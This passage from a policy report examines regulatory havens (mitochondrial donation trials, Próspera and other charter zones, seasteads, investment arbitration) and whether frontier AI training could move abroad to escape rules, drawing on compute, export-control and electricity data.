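Critics can fairly say that permissive countries exposed women and children to a treatment nobody had properly tested. The women in Kyiv and Athens did not have the faulty mitochondria that might have justified the risk. The Greek trial had no comparison group, so it cannot show that spindle transfer helped the couples more than another round of IVF. Its investigators accepted that claims of effectiveness would be premature. Zhang's patient had a much stronger reason to try, but the boy's parents later declined further tests of his mitochondrial DNA unless he medically needed them. With so little follow-up, other families can learn very little from this single case.

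On the other hand, the Greek trial provided evidence that Britain needed. Laboratory work had suggested that the mother's mitochondria might return, and in the sixth Greek child they did. Hyslop and colleagues cite this as a reason to doubt that the technique will always prevent disease. Because the mother was healthy, doctors learned of the danger without a child falling ill.

Other jurisdictions could learn from the Greek trial because its investigators registered it, tested the children's DNA and published the unwelcome result. Permission alone would not have produced that knowledge. The Kyiv clinic has published far less about a similar number of children, and He Jiankui's experiment taught scientists little about safety that they could not have learned from embryos in a dish. Anyone who defends a haven as a source of evidence should therefore ask whether it requires its clinics to measure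 and publish what happens to their patients.

### How much harm one move can do

The table includes 14 children from Mexico, Ukraine and Greece. If each had faced a hypothetical 10% chance of serious harm, the expected number of injured children would be 1.4. This would be a tragedy for their families but no danger to the rest of the world. A ban on a medical treatment can therefore be worthwhile even if a few dozen patients evade it every year, but a single evasion could defeat a ban on AI projects capable of causing a worldwide catastrophe.

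Heritable changes can affect people beyond the original patients, but they spread slowly. If a person with one edited copy of a gene has two children, on average one inherits the edit, so the number of carriers tends not to grow unless the edit helps them have more children. Mitochondrial DNA passes only through mothers, so the boy whose embryo went to Mexico cannot pass his on. Other governments would have decades to notice a problem and warn the families.

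Editing could affect society faster if it became popular. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, told Undark that some parents might edit their children reluctantly because others were doing so. One haven with enough clinics could then undermine restrictions in many other countries, even if each birth were harmless to everyone else.

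## Charter cities, special zones and seasteads

A company that finds no country with suitable laws can ask a government to make an exception for a few square kilometres, or try to settle where no government has authority. Special economic zones, charter cities and seasteads differ in how much they depart from national law. In a special economic zone, the government charges lower taxes or customs duties and issues permits faster, but most national law still applies. The United Nations' trade and development body counted almost 5,400 zones in 2019. A charter city has its own rules for most commercial matters, and often its own courts, but remains part of the host country. A seastead is a permanent settlement at sea whose founders want as much independence as possible.

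### The advocates' case

The economist Paul Romer proposed charter cities in 2009 as a remedy for poverty. He argued that bad rules keep many countries poor, and that people who profit from those rules block reform. A government could avoid this opposition by setting aside empty land for a city with better rules and letting people choose whether to move there. Investors might not trust the government to keep the new rules in place, so a foreign country with a good reputation could guarantee them or even run the city. Astral Codex Ten's *Prospectus On Próspera* suggests Switzerland as an example.

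Patri Friedman, who co-founded the Seasteading Institute in 2008, thinks of government as an industry with too little competition. In *Seasteading: Competitive Governments on the Ocean* (2012), he and Brad Taylor argue that starting a new government on land usually takes an election victory, a revolution or a war, and that switching governments is expensive for citizens. If homes and offices floated, they argue, dissatisfied residents could tow them to another settlement, and governments would have to treat people well to keep them.

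Romer and Friedman both rely on people's freedom to come and go. That freedom may restrain a city from mistreating its residents, but it does little to protect outsiders. If a laboratory in the city endangers people on another continent, the residents may have no reason to leave.

### Whether zones raise growth

The advocates' favourite example is Shenzhen, which had roughly 300,000 inhabitants when China made part of it a special economic zone in 1980 and now has more than 17 million. But it lies next to Hong Kong, so it might have grown quickly under any reasonable rules.

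Jin Wang (2013), in *The Economic Impact of Special Economic Zones*, compared Chinese municipalities that received zones earlier with those that received them later. The zones increased foreign investment without driving out domestic investment, and raised wages more than they raised the local cost of living. Results elsewhere have been weaker. Susanne Frick, Andrés Rodríguez-Pose and Michael Wong (2019) used satellite images of night-time lights to track 346 zones in 22 countries, and found that fast growth was hard to sustain. Larger zones tended to do better, while generous tax breaks seemed to make little difference.

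These studies cover ordinary zones. There are too few charter cities for a similar test, and Romer's argument depends on rules that most ordinary zones do not change.

### The Honduran zone law

Honduras amended its constitution in 2011 to allow charter cities. Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), an article hostile to the project, reports that the Supreme Court struck down the scheme in October 2012. That December, Congress removed four of the judges responsible, and in January 2013 it approved a new amendment for "zones for employment and economic development", or ZEDEs. Romer had already left the project. He complained that a transparency commission he was supposed to chair did not legally exist, and that the government had signed a deal with a developer without telling him. Private investors would run the zones, without the foreign government he had wanted as guarantor.

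The best-known zone, Próspera, dates from 2017 and lies mostly on the Honduran island of Roatán. *The Honduran ZEDE Law from Ideation to Action* (2022) names Ciudad Morazán, on the mainland, as the second to open. Honduras Próspera's *Claimants' Memorial* (2025), a pleading in the American company's case against Honduras, describes the zone's legal powers. Under the 2013 law, a zone could collect its own taxes within set limits and run its own courts, police and schools. National criminal law still applied unless the Honduran Congress approved an alternative, and 90% of the zone's workers had to be Honduran.

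By January 2022 Próspera covered 1,006 acres, or about four square kilometres. It taxed personal income at an effective rate of 5% and business revenue at 1%. Retired judges from Arizona hear cases online, according to Bloomberg Law's *Libertarian City Dream in Honduras Becomes $11 Billion Nightmare*. The company behind the zone planned to profit from rising land values and from fees for governing. It also helps choose the council that approves the zone's rules, so it has a financial interest in attracting the firms it regulates.

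### Choosing a rulebook

A firm in a regulated industry can choose between three kinds of rules, as Próspera's *Agriculture Construction Food Industry* explains:

- **Foreign or Honduran rules.** The firm follows the regulations of Honduras or a listed foreign country as if it were operating there.
- **Its own rules.** The firm writes a set of rules and asks the zone to adopt them.
- **Liability alone.** The firm follows no specific rulebook, but owes its victims three times the damage it causes. Its owners and managers are also personally liable, up to the amount they invested or earned in the past year.

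According to Próspera, a firm's own rules must protect people at least as well as the rules of the 35 foreign countries the zone lists. The options in Próspera's *Health Industry* range from Switzerland and Japan to El Salvador and Dubai. Once the zone had adopted a firm's proposal, the Honduran oversight committee was meant to approve it within 15 days, compared with 60 for an ordinary new statute, according to Próspera's *Petition for Optimal Regulation*.

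Firms and professionals also need insurance. According to Próspera's *Regulatory Insurance*, an applicant must describe its services and premises and name an expert who will certify that it takes reasonable care. An insurer that expects to pay for accidents has good reason to examine risky projects. But Próspera's *Energy Manufacturing Industry* refers to annual limits on the losses covered, so the insurer has little reason to consider damage far above the limit.

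Letting developers choose which listed country's rules apply to them would seriously weaken any limit on hazardous AI work. If 35 of the 36 countries forbade a dangerous kind of training and one had no rule about it, a developer could choose that country's rules. Requiring custom rules to match those of the listed countries would also offer little protection while few of those countries restrict such training.

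### Gene therapy on Roatán

Minicircle, a Texas biotechnology company, used the zone to test a gene therapy that American regulators had not approved. Doctors inject small rings of DNA that make the body produce more follistatin, a protein that promotes muscle growth. The company hopes this will slow ageing and has offered the treatment for about $25,000. According to la diaria's *Próspera*, the zone reports that Bryan Johnson, an American entrepreneur known for his attempts to live longer, received a gene therapy there in 2024.

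Próspera claims that its rules can shorten medical research by up to 70%. Fernando García Rodríguez, who led the previous Honduran government's campaign against the zones, told la diaria that the research on Roatán lacked any certification. Both claims could be true, because companies spend much of their medical research time satisfying regulators, and the zone leaves more of the checking to insurers. As with mitochondrial donation, patients bear most of the risk. The trials are evidence that a zone can attract a small, specialised activity within a few years of opening.

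### Repeal and the years after it

Xiomara Castro won the presidency in late 2021 after campaigning against the zones. In April 2022 Congress repealed the ZEDE law. It also began to repeal the constitutional amendment, but that repeal required a second vote, which never took place.

On 20 September 2024, Honduras's Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the zones were unconstitutional. El Heraldo's *La PGR espera que Próspera busque conciliación con el Estado de Honduras* reports that the judges voted eight to seven to make the ruling retroactive, so that legally the zones had never existed.

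Próspera nevertheless kept operating. Its lawyers acknowledge that Honduras stopped short of closing it, although they complain that police forced their way onto company property. In July 2026 Próspera announced a biotechnology partnership with a subsidiary of the German company Merck KGaA, according to La Prensa's *Próspera firma alianza con empresa alemana y anuncia proyectos de innovación* (2026).

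The country's new president, Nasry Asfura, is friendlier to foreign investors than Castro was, but the court's ruling still binds his government. On 21 September 2026 the state's lawyers filed a criminal complaint for treason against two men acting as officials of the zone. One had sworn in the other as its "civil prosecutor" six days earlier. The complaint does not name the company as a defendant, but El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026) reports that the company proposed talks on 22 September and promised to attract more than $1 billion of investment if it reached an agreement. The head of the state's legal office said he was open to conciliation but had to enforce the ruling.

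More than four years after the repeal, Honduras has neither closed Próspera nor accepted it. For a gene-therapy clinic, this unresolved status is mostly a problem for investors, but an AI developer could complete many training runs in four years. Honduras could presumably have acted faster if it had thought the zone immediately endangered the country, but it might not if the danger fell mainly on foreigners.

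### The claim against Honduras

Honduras Próspera brought its claim under a trade agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic. The agreement lets investors take a government to arbitration. This case is before the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank Group.

The company argues that Honduras promised it legal stability for 50 years. The ZEDE law guaranteed that investors would keep their existing rights for at least ten years after any repeal. A 2014 investment treaty with Kuwait promised Kuwaiti investors in the zones 50 years of stability, and the ZEDE law extended to everyone in the zones any better treatment that Honduras granted under a trade agreement. If the tribunal accepts this argument, a treaty with one country will protect investors of every nationality well beyond the term of the government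 that signed it.

The claim against Honduras stood at $10.7 billion in March 2025, according to Law360's *ICSID Tribunal Rejects Honduras’ Objection To Island City Investors’ $10B Claim* (2025). That is more than a quarter of the country's annual GDP. In October 2025 the company asked the tribunal to restore its rights in the zone or, failing that, to award it $1.63 billion. That sum is roughly ten times the $166 million or so the company had raised, because it includes the profits the company expected to make.

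Honduras tried to escape the system by leaving the ICSID convention, with effect from August 2024, but the case continued. In March 2026 the tribunal refused to hear Honduras's objections separately before the main dispute. One objection relies on the trade agreement's exception for a state's essential security interests. In ICSID's *Procedural Order No 6* (2026), the tribunal doubted that this exception affected its power to hear the case, and thought that deciding the point would probably require examining the merits closely. Asfura's government has since rejoined the convention, with effect from 16 August, according to ICSID (2026). Critics cited in IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026) fear that this favours foreign investors over the rights of local communities.

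### How much a treaty slows new rules

Suppose new evidence shows that a laboratory in a zone costs its host $100 million a year more in expected damage than it brings in. The host would normally close it. But if the owner had a 50% chance of winning $1.6 billion in arbitration, closing the laboratory would cost the host an expected $800 million, equal to eight years of those net losses. A government facing an election in two years might leave it open.

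Governments have sometimes delayed rules for this reason. New Zealand waited several years to require plain packaging for cigarettes while the tobacco company Philip Morris challenged Australia's law under an investment treaty. Australia won, and Uruguay defeated a similar claim by Philip Morris in 2016. Germany also changed its policy on a hazardous technology when it decided, after the Fukushima accident in 2011, to close its nuclear power stations sooner. It went through with the closures, but in 2021 it agreed to pay four energy companies about €2.4 billion. More than half went to the Swedish company Vattenfall, which had brought a treaty claim.

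These claims can therefore slow a government down, but a determined one can overcome them, especially if it is rich. Many treaties also leave room for safety rules. Under the agreement in the Honduran case, fair and non-discriminatory measures to protect public safety will rarely count as expropriation, though investors can also complain of unfair treatment. Governments that want to keep the power to restrict AI could exclude such restrictions from investor claims in future treaties. The CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement, already lets its members do this for tobacco control.

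### Freedom Cities

In March 2023, while campaigning for president, Donald Trump proposed a contest to design up to ten "Freedom Cities" on empty federal land. After he took office, a group with links to Próspera lobbied for cities that would be exempt from some federal regulations. Its supporters discussed several legal routes, including an act of Congress, an executive order and agreements between states.

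Congress had passed no such law by the end of 2025, and no Freedom City exists. But the administration has offered AI developers land and faster permits without creating a new city or legal system. In July 2025 the Department of Energy selected four of its own sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, for AI data centres and the power plants to supply them.

### The law of the sea

Seasteaders cannot get far from other countries' laws by building a short distance offshore. Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a coastal state's powers depend on distance:

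- **Up to 12 nautical miles (22 km):** The state is sovereign, though foreign ships may pass through peacefully.
- **Up to 200 nautical miles (370 km):** The state has the exclusive right to authorise and regulate artificial islands, and installations with an economic purpose.
- **Beyond that, on the high seas:** No state can claim sovereignty. Ships are normally subject only to the state where they are registered, known as the flag state.

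Under the convention, an artificial island has no territorial waters. A ship without a flag has no government to protect it, and any country's warships may board it. Founders of a seastead on the high seas would therefore usually need a state willing to register their vessel, and they would have to live under that state's law. They would also remain subject to some of their home countries' laws.

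### Three attempts

The Seasteading Institute signed a memorandum with French Polynesia in January 2017 to explore building a floating settlement with special legal status in a sheltered lagoon. Many residents objected to giving wealthy foreigners a tax refuge in their waters. The government let the memorandum lapse at the end of the year and pointed out that it had never been legally binding.

In early 2019 an American, Chad Elwartowski, and his Thai partner moved into a small floating cabin more than 12 nautical miles off Phuket, believing it was outside Thailand's jurisdiction. The Thai authorities accused them of threatening national sovereignty, an offence that can carry the death penalty. The couple fled before the navy boarded the cabin in April and towed it ashore, within days of deciding to act. They might have argued that Thailand had no jurisdiction over the cabin because a private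 home has no economic purpose, but no court ruled on this.

Elwartowski and two partners then bought a cruise ship in 2020 for about $9.5 million, renamed it Satoshi after the inventor of Bitcoin, and planned to moor it off Panama as a floating community. Sophie Elmhirst reported in the Guardian (2021) that Panama insisted the Satoshi remain legally a ship, subject to maritime rules, and that the partners could not find an insurer. They sold it within months, before any residents moved in and without any nearby state having to intervene.

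### What enclaves could add to AI risk

No charter city or seastead has announced a large AI training run. Próspera claims more than 500 active companies, but the early tenants its lawyers listed include a Montessori school, a drone delivery service and a remote-staffing firm. Its best-known office building has room for 75 people. Tercera Información names Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, among the financiers linked to the project, but OpenAI has not announced a data centre there.

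An AI seastead announced in autumn 2023 was an art project. After President Biden ordered developers of very large models to report their safety tests, a company called Del Complex advertised barges carrying thousands of advanced chips in international waters, each supposedly its own sovereign state. A real barge would have needed a country's flag, and its owners would have had to buy the chips and get power and fuel from somewhere.

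Ordinary special economic zones are different. The Malaysian state of Johor has many large data centres, some of them used for AI, and much of the state now belongs to a special economic zone that Malaysia and Singapore agreed in January 2025. But the building boom began before the zone existed. The zone offers lower taxes and easier permits but doesn't exempt companies from safety rules, so if Malaysia restricted dangerous training, it could enforce the restriction in the zone.

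An enclave depends on its host much more than an ordinary country depends on its neighbours. Roatán has its own small electricity grid, but its supplies arrive through ports and an airport that Honduras can close. Even a zone exempt from customs duties cannot import chips if the host stops them at the border. A host that wants an AI haven can usually create one by changing its national law, as Argentina's government tried to do, so an enclave adds fairly little risk. It mainly speeds up the change and makes it more expensive for a later government to reverse.

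These effects matter most for hazardous work that needs little equipment. A zone like Próspera, in Honduras, already has biotechnology companies, can approve new rules quickly and has a legal status that the Honduran government has disputed for years. A small team there could use an open-weight model to help design biological agents, and would need a laboratory and an internet connection but not a large data centre. Honduran criminal law would still apply, but officials could not enforce it until they found out what the team was doing.

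## Whether frontier AI development can move abroad

A frontier developer needs far more chips, power, staff and money than a small team in a Honduran zone would. The developer could send its model files abroad in an afternoon, but building a new site with enough chips and power takes years.

### Where the world's AI compute is

*Geopolitics of AI*, by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The estimates rest largely on customs records. A count limited to large clusters of chips gave the United States about three-quarters and China 15% in May 2025, according to Epoch AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025), which describes the database of clusters, cautions that a cluster's location does not necessarily determine who uses it,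 because customers can use many of them remotely.

China's share of the world's AI compute depends on whether one counts smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, but that figure leaves out smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both smuggled and rented chips, and estimates that China can use about an eighth of the world's AI compute. Ownership of AI compute is even more concentrated than its location. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

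The table shows the five largest AI data centres by power that Epoch AI tracks. The last column gives the number of H100s, a common Nvidia chip, that would match each site's computing power.

| Site | Location | Power for computing | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | Indiana | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | Tennessee | 946 MW | 1,112,000 |
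| Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | Texas | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | Georgia | 636 MW | 769,000 |
| Nusajaya (DayOne) | Johor, Malaysia | 473 MW | 584,000 |

For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) notes that about one in five power estimates is off by more than a factor of 1.4. The computing figures are also estimates.

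The Malaysian site is large enough to train advanced models. Its chips can perform up to 1.16 × 10²¹ low-precision operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya*. If a training run used all of them and achieved a fifth of that speed, it would complete 10²⁶ operations in about five days. An American rule of January 2025 used that threshold to identify the most advanced models, as Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) explains. The largest training runs have grown since then, but a run with twenty times as many operations would still take only about a hundred days.

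### Chips and the rules attached to them

AI chips can be shipped anywhere, but American export rules still apply to them after they arrive. According to Stanford HAI (2026), a university institute that publishes an annual review of AI, Nvidia supplies more than 60% of the world's AI compute, Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Because these chips depend on American technology, a haven could not legally buy a large supply without the US government's consent.

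The main alternative supplier of AI chips is China's Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% as much by 2028 unless it can get foreign memory chips. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its expected domestic supply of usable memory that year, Epoch AI estimates that its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

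The United States has not used its control of the technology consistently. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed its policy on selling certain advanced chips to China (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). One condition in the Federal Register is that shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of its shipments to American users. A manufacturer that delivered 2 million units of a chip in the United States could therefore apply to send up to 1 million to China. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that selling China 3 million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI compute than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029.

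### Chinese companies that train abroad

Chinese developers have already moved frontier training across borders. They could not lawfully buy the best American chips, but US rules did not clearly stop them from renting those chips abroad. Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, trained some of their latest models in data centres in Singapore and Malaysia, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in Jacobs's *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*. The data centres' owners were not Chinese, so they could buy the chips. DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, had stockpiled enough Nvidia chips to keep training in China.

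Distance was a minor obstacle to training AI abroad. Fortune (2025) explains that online games and stock trading need data centres close to their users because every millisecond counts, but during training no user is waiting for an answer. ByteDance later planned to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia, worth more than $2.5 billion, according to The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026). The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that by autumn 2026 rented chips abroad supplied 24% of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another 22%, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*.

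The Commerce Department moved to stop most of this renting in November 2026. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the new rule requires a licence if a data centre anywhere in the world provides more than a set amount of compute to a company headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, or about 0.1% of the Nusajaya site. Operators that already have such customers must get a licence within 90 days or drop them. The rule exempts purely commercial uses such as social media.

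The new rule may be open to legal challenge. The department previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out. It now maintains that a 2023 rule prohibited the practice all along, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The new rule also has gaps, as Chinese companies can still rent data centres in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*.

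The rule nevertheless quickly affected Malaysia. A day after it came into force, a data-centre operator that supplies Alibaba gave up its deposit on a $49 million land deal. The United States then blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singaporean company with large data centres in the region, and Malaysia told its own operators not to serve it, according to The Straits Times' *Sudden chill amid a boom* (2026). Malaysia had gained a great deal from Chinese demand, but American companies were its largest foreign investors.

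This is the best-documented case of frontier developers moving work to avoid a rule. They moved only the computation, while their headquarters and most of their engineers stayed in China. The US government took about three years after the 2023 rule to close the gap explicitly. But the rule they avoided denied them chips and did not require them to make their models safer. A developer escaping a safety rule could still buy chips at home, so it would have less need to rent computing power abroad unless the rule forbade the training itself.

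### Electricity and time

Few countries have enough electricity for several of the largest sites. Thirty gigawatts is about thirty times what New Carlisle uses for computing. It would be roughly 5% of the average load on American grids and 2.5% of the load on China's, according to Epoch AI (2025), but a far larger share of the load in a smaller country. Small countries can still host one or two large sites.

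Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* models the profitability of sites and finds that how soon a site can get electricity matters more than energy prices or tax incentives. A haven with lenient rules but a five-year wait for a grid connection would therefore attract few developers. Delays in getting electricity could also push American companies abroad. The Institute for Progress estimates that most new AI data-centre capacity would have to be outside the United States if American power generation kept growing at its recent pace.

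DayOne's site in Malaysia gives an idea of how long a move would take. Builders began clearing the land in June 2023. The first two buildings were running by the end of 2024 with 50 MW, and the site reached 473 MW in October 2026, at an estimated cost of $17.9 billion. Some of the largest projects elsewhere have gone from empty land to operation in less than two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. But the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that continues, the record will be about five times as high by the time a company has spent two years copying today's largest site.

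Renting compute is much faster than building data centres. Epoch AI points out that the leading laboratories use only part of the world's AI compute, and the new American rule has left operators in South-East Asia looking for customers. One of them, Aolani, which supplied ByteDance, wants American companies to make up at least 70% of its clients by mid-2027.

The Gulf states have also attracted AI developers with energy and money. In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, on a campus that may reach five gigawatts. The data centre needed American permission for its chips. That November the Commerce Department allowed an Emirati company and a Saudi company each to import the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's latest chips. War is another obstacle, and in April 2026 Epoch AI warned that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow construction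 and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

OpenAI and Sur Energy's plan in Argentina was less advanced when they announced it in October 2025. They had signed a letter of intent for a site in Patagonia that could cost up to $25 billion and have a capacity of up to 500 MW, about the size of Nusajaya. The Gulf and Argentine projects would put a lot of compute outside the United States, but their backers did not present either as a way to avoid safety rules.

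### Staff, money and model files

A laboratory's staff can work far from its chips. Google DeepMind, for example, has its headquarters in London, an ocean away from most of Google's data centres. Democratic governments rarely stop people from emigrating, so researchers who dislike one country's rules can join a laboratory elsewhere. But a few dozen people who leave cannot take a frontier laboratory's machines with them, and persuading thousands of employees and their families to move is much harder.

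A country may still have power over a company that has left it. Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December. The Chinese government opened a review of the sale the following month.

Few countries could pay for frontier development themselves. America's largest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Outside the United States and China, the Gulf states are the most obvious exception. Their sovereign funds can afford a site on the scale of Nusajaya, and the Emirati fund MGX has already invested in OpenAI and xAI.

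Model files are by far the easiest input to move. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. A US rule issued in January 2025 required a licence to export the parameters of the most advanced unpublished models, but the government soon announced that it would not enforce the rule and rescinded it in November 2026. A company could therefore take a trained model abroad and run it on a much smaller site than training requires.

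### The argument that American companies cannot leave

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that the US government could easily, and probably would, stop a frontier developer from moving abroad to escape American control completely. Such a developer could not keep using American data centres, because the government could still tell their owners to cut it off.

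A company trying to move abroad would first face US export controls. Shipping chips abroad counts as an export even if the company keeps them, and the president can tighten the rules without asking Congress. The president could also use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law on threats from abroad, to freeze the company's assets and block its dealings with foreigners. The company could not avoid these measures by leaving secretly, because it would have to move hundreds or thousands of people and perhaps millions of chips.

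A company might instead abandon its American property and start again abroad. Redwood Research thinks the company would then lose its position at the frontier. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have almost all their AI data centres in the United States, and the US government could press chipmakers elsewhere not to supply the company. The company would also lose access to American banks and investors, and to any foreign bank that wanted to keep doing business in the United States. FATCA, the law that made foreign banks report Americans' accounts, relied on similar pressure.

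The essay also predicts that politicians of both parties would support drastic action. It compares the shock to that of Lockheed Martin, the arms manufacturer, announcing a move to Canada. It concludes that AI companies cannot credibly threaten to leave if they are regulated, and that keeping them in the country would be much easier for the government than nationalising them.

### How well the argument holds up

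The relaxed policy on chip sales to China shows that a president may choose not to use these powers. Redwood Research replies that Nvidia's sales bring profits and jobs to the United States, whereas a departing laboratory would take them away. It adds that the government can stop chip sales if chips become more important, but can hardly force a company to return. The November 2026 rule supports this reply, because it tightened controls that the same administration had loosened in January.

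The emergency law is a less certain tool. It requires an unusual threat that comes at least substantially from abroad, and an American company's wish to leave may not qualify. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the law did not authorise President Trump's tariffs. Redwood Research considers that decision mostly irrelevant because a freeze, unlike a tariff, is not a tax. But the law also protects the export of "informational materials", which federal courts cited in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. It is unclear whether model parameters would be protected too.

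Smuggling is a more serious problem for the argument than the essay allows. The essay says that smugglers often move chips in batches of a few thousand, far fewer than a frontier company would need. But Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China in total by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle estimate exceeds the computing capacity of the entire Nusajaya site. The authorities also had few people to look for smuggled chips, with only eight export-control officers stationed around the world in 2025. Smuggling on this scale suggests that a less conspicuous developer than OpenAI, with a patient government behind it, could collect enough chips for a dangerous project. It doesn't show that OpenAI itself could leave unnoticed, because many buyers shared the smuggled chips.

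The argument is weakest against a gradual move, because the AI industry is growing so fast that a company could shift most of its compute abroad just by installing new chips there. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of about 2.5 each year, according to Epoch AI. Suppose a company's compute grows at that rate, from 100 units, all in the United States, to 250 after one year and 625 after two. If the company left its old chips in place and put every new unit abroad, 60% of its compute would be abroad after one year and 84% after two.

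Redwood Research expects a gradual departure to provoke a backlash too, and notes that a rule under President Biden would have required companies to keep at least half their compute in the United States. But the government rescinded that rule in November 2026. The replacement rule makes it harder to ship chips to five countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, but exempts recipients headquartered in the United States if they report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). American developers can therefore expand in those countries more easily than their competitors.

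A company that expanded this way would still be subject to American law because its owners, bank accounts and headquarters would be in the United States. Congress could extend a training limit to its foreign data centres with a law like the CLOUD Act. But if Congress or the president waited until most of the machines were in countries that would protect the company, the government could no longer send inspectors, and freezing the company's assets would no longer stop the chips from running.

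Redwood Research's conclusion about bargaining applies mainly to the federal government. California cannot stop a laboratory from moving to Texas, and Britain has no control over Nvidia's chips. A threat to leave can work even on a government that could block the move, if ministers fear losing future investment or already want a reason to weaken the rules.

### Threats to leave

In May 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply but would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not. Two days later he said that OpenAI had no plans to leave. The EU adopted the Act in 2024, including rules for general-purpose models, and OpenAI continued to sell its products there. In 2025 it signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for developers of such models.

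OpenAI trained its main models in the United States, so it had threatened to withdraw a product, not to relocate its research. Withdrawing a product is much easier than moving research. It is hard to tell how much Altman's remark affected the law, because OpenAI was also lobbying officials in private for lighter treatment of general-purpose systems, and European companies and governments wanted some of the same changes.

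OpenAI applied milder pressure in Britain during a 2025 copyright dispute. The government's preferred plan would have let AI companies train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. OpenAI wanted a broader exception with no opt-out, and presented it as a way for Britain to attract AI investment. It did not get the exception that year, but in July it signed an agreement with the government to explore expanding its London office and investing in British data centres.

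The closest thing to a threat to move over a safety rule came in August 2024, when OpenAI warned that a California bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The bill, which OpenAI opposed, would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophes. Its author replied that the bill would apply to any developer doing business in California, wherever its headquarters were. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, mainly on the grounds that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them. A year later he signed the milder law that now requires reports on catastrophic risks, and the leading laboratories stayed in the state.

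No frontier developer is publicly known to have moved its training to another country to escape a safety rule. This is only weak evidence that none would, because hardly any government has adopted a rule strict enough to justify moving. Chinese companies responded quickly when a rule cut off something they badly needed, and a ban on large training runs might have a similar effect on companies elsewhere.

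### Data centres at sea and in orbit

Working data centres at sea are small and close to land. Microsoft kept 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, but later ended the project. Chinese companies have put commercial data centres under water off Hainan and near Shanghai. The one near Shanghai has a planned capacity of 24 MW, about a twentieth of Nusajaya's. These projects use the sea for cooling and get their electricity and network connections from nearby. They lie in waters where the coastal state can inspect or close them. Farther out, a barge would be under its flag state's law, like any seastead.

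Orbital computing is at an even earlier stage. In November 2025 an American start-up, Starcloud, launched a satellite with a single H100 and used it to train a very small language model. Google plans to launch two test satellites in early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would work as data centres. The solar panels of the International Space Station supply roughly 100 kilowatts, so matching the power at New Carlisle would take the panels of about 10,000 such stations.

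Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it, and governments must authorise and supervise their companies' activities in space. A small state could offer lenient registration, as Panama does for ships. American export rules do not treat a launch into space as an export, so the chip controls in Redwood Research's argument might not stop an American company from sending its chips into orbit. But the company would still need a launch licence, and few rockets outside the United States and China could carry enough equipment. Inspectors could not easily visit satellites in orbit, so a government that wanted to limit how the satellites were used would have to set conditions before the launch or control the ground stations that communicate with them.

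## How fast dangerous capability becomes cheap

Few jurisdictions could host a frontier training run, but developers need less compute every year to reach any given level of ability. If training a dangerous system takes a huge data centre today and a small one in three years, a limit that relies on the scarcity of huge data centres will work for about three years.

### Why the cost falls

Better algorithms and data reduce the number of operations a developer needs to reach a given capability. The developer might change how the model processes text, for example, or remove useless pages from the training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data may account for most of the gains. Better chips also make each operation cheaper. If a dollar buys twice as many operations every two years, roughly the pace of Moore's law, it buys about 1.4 times as many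 each year.

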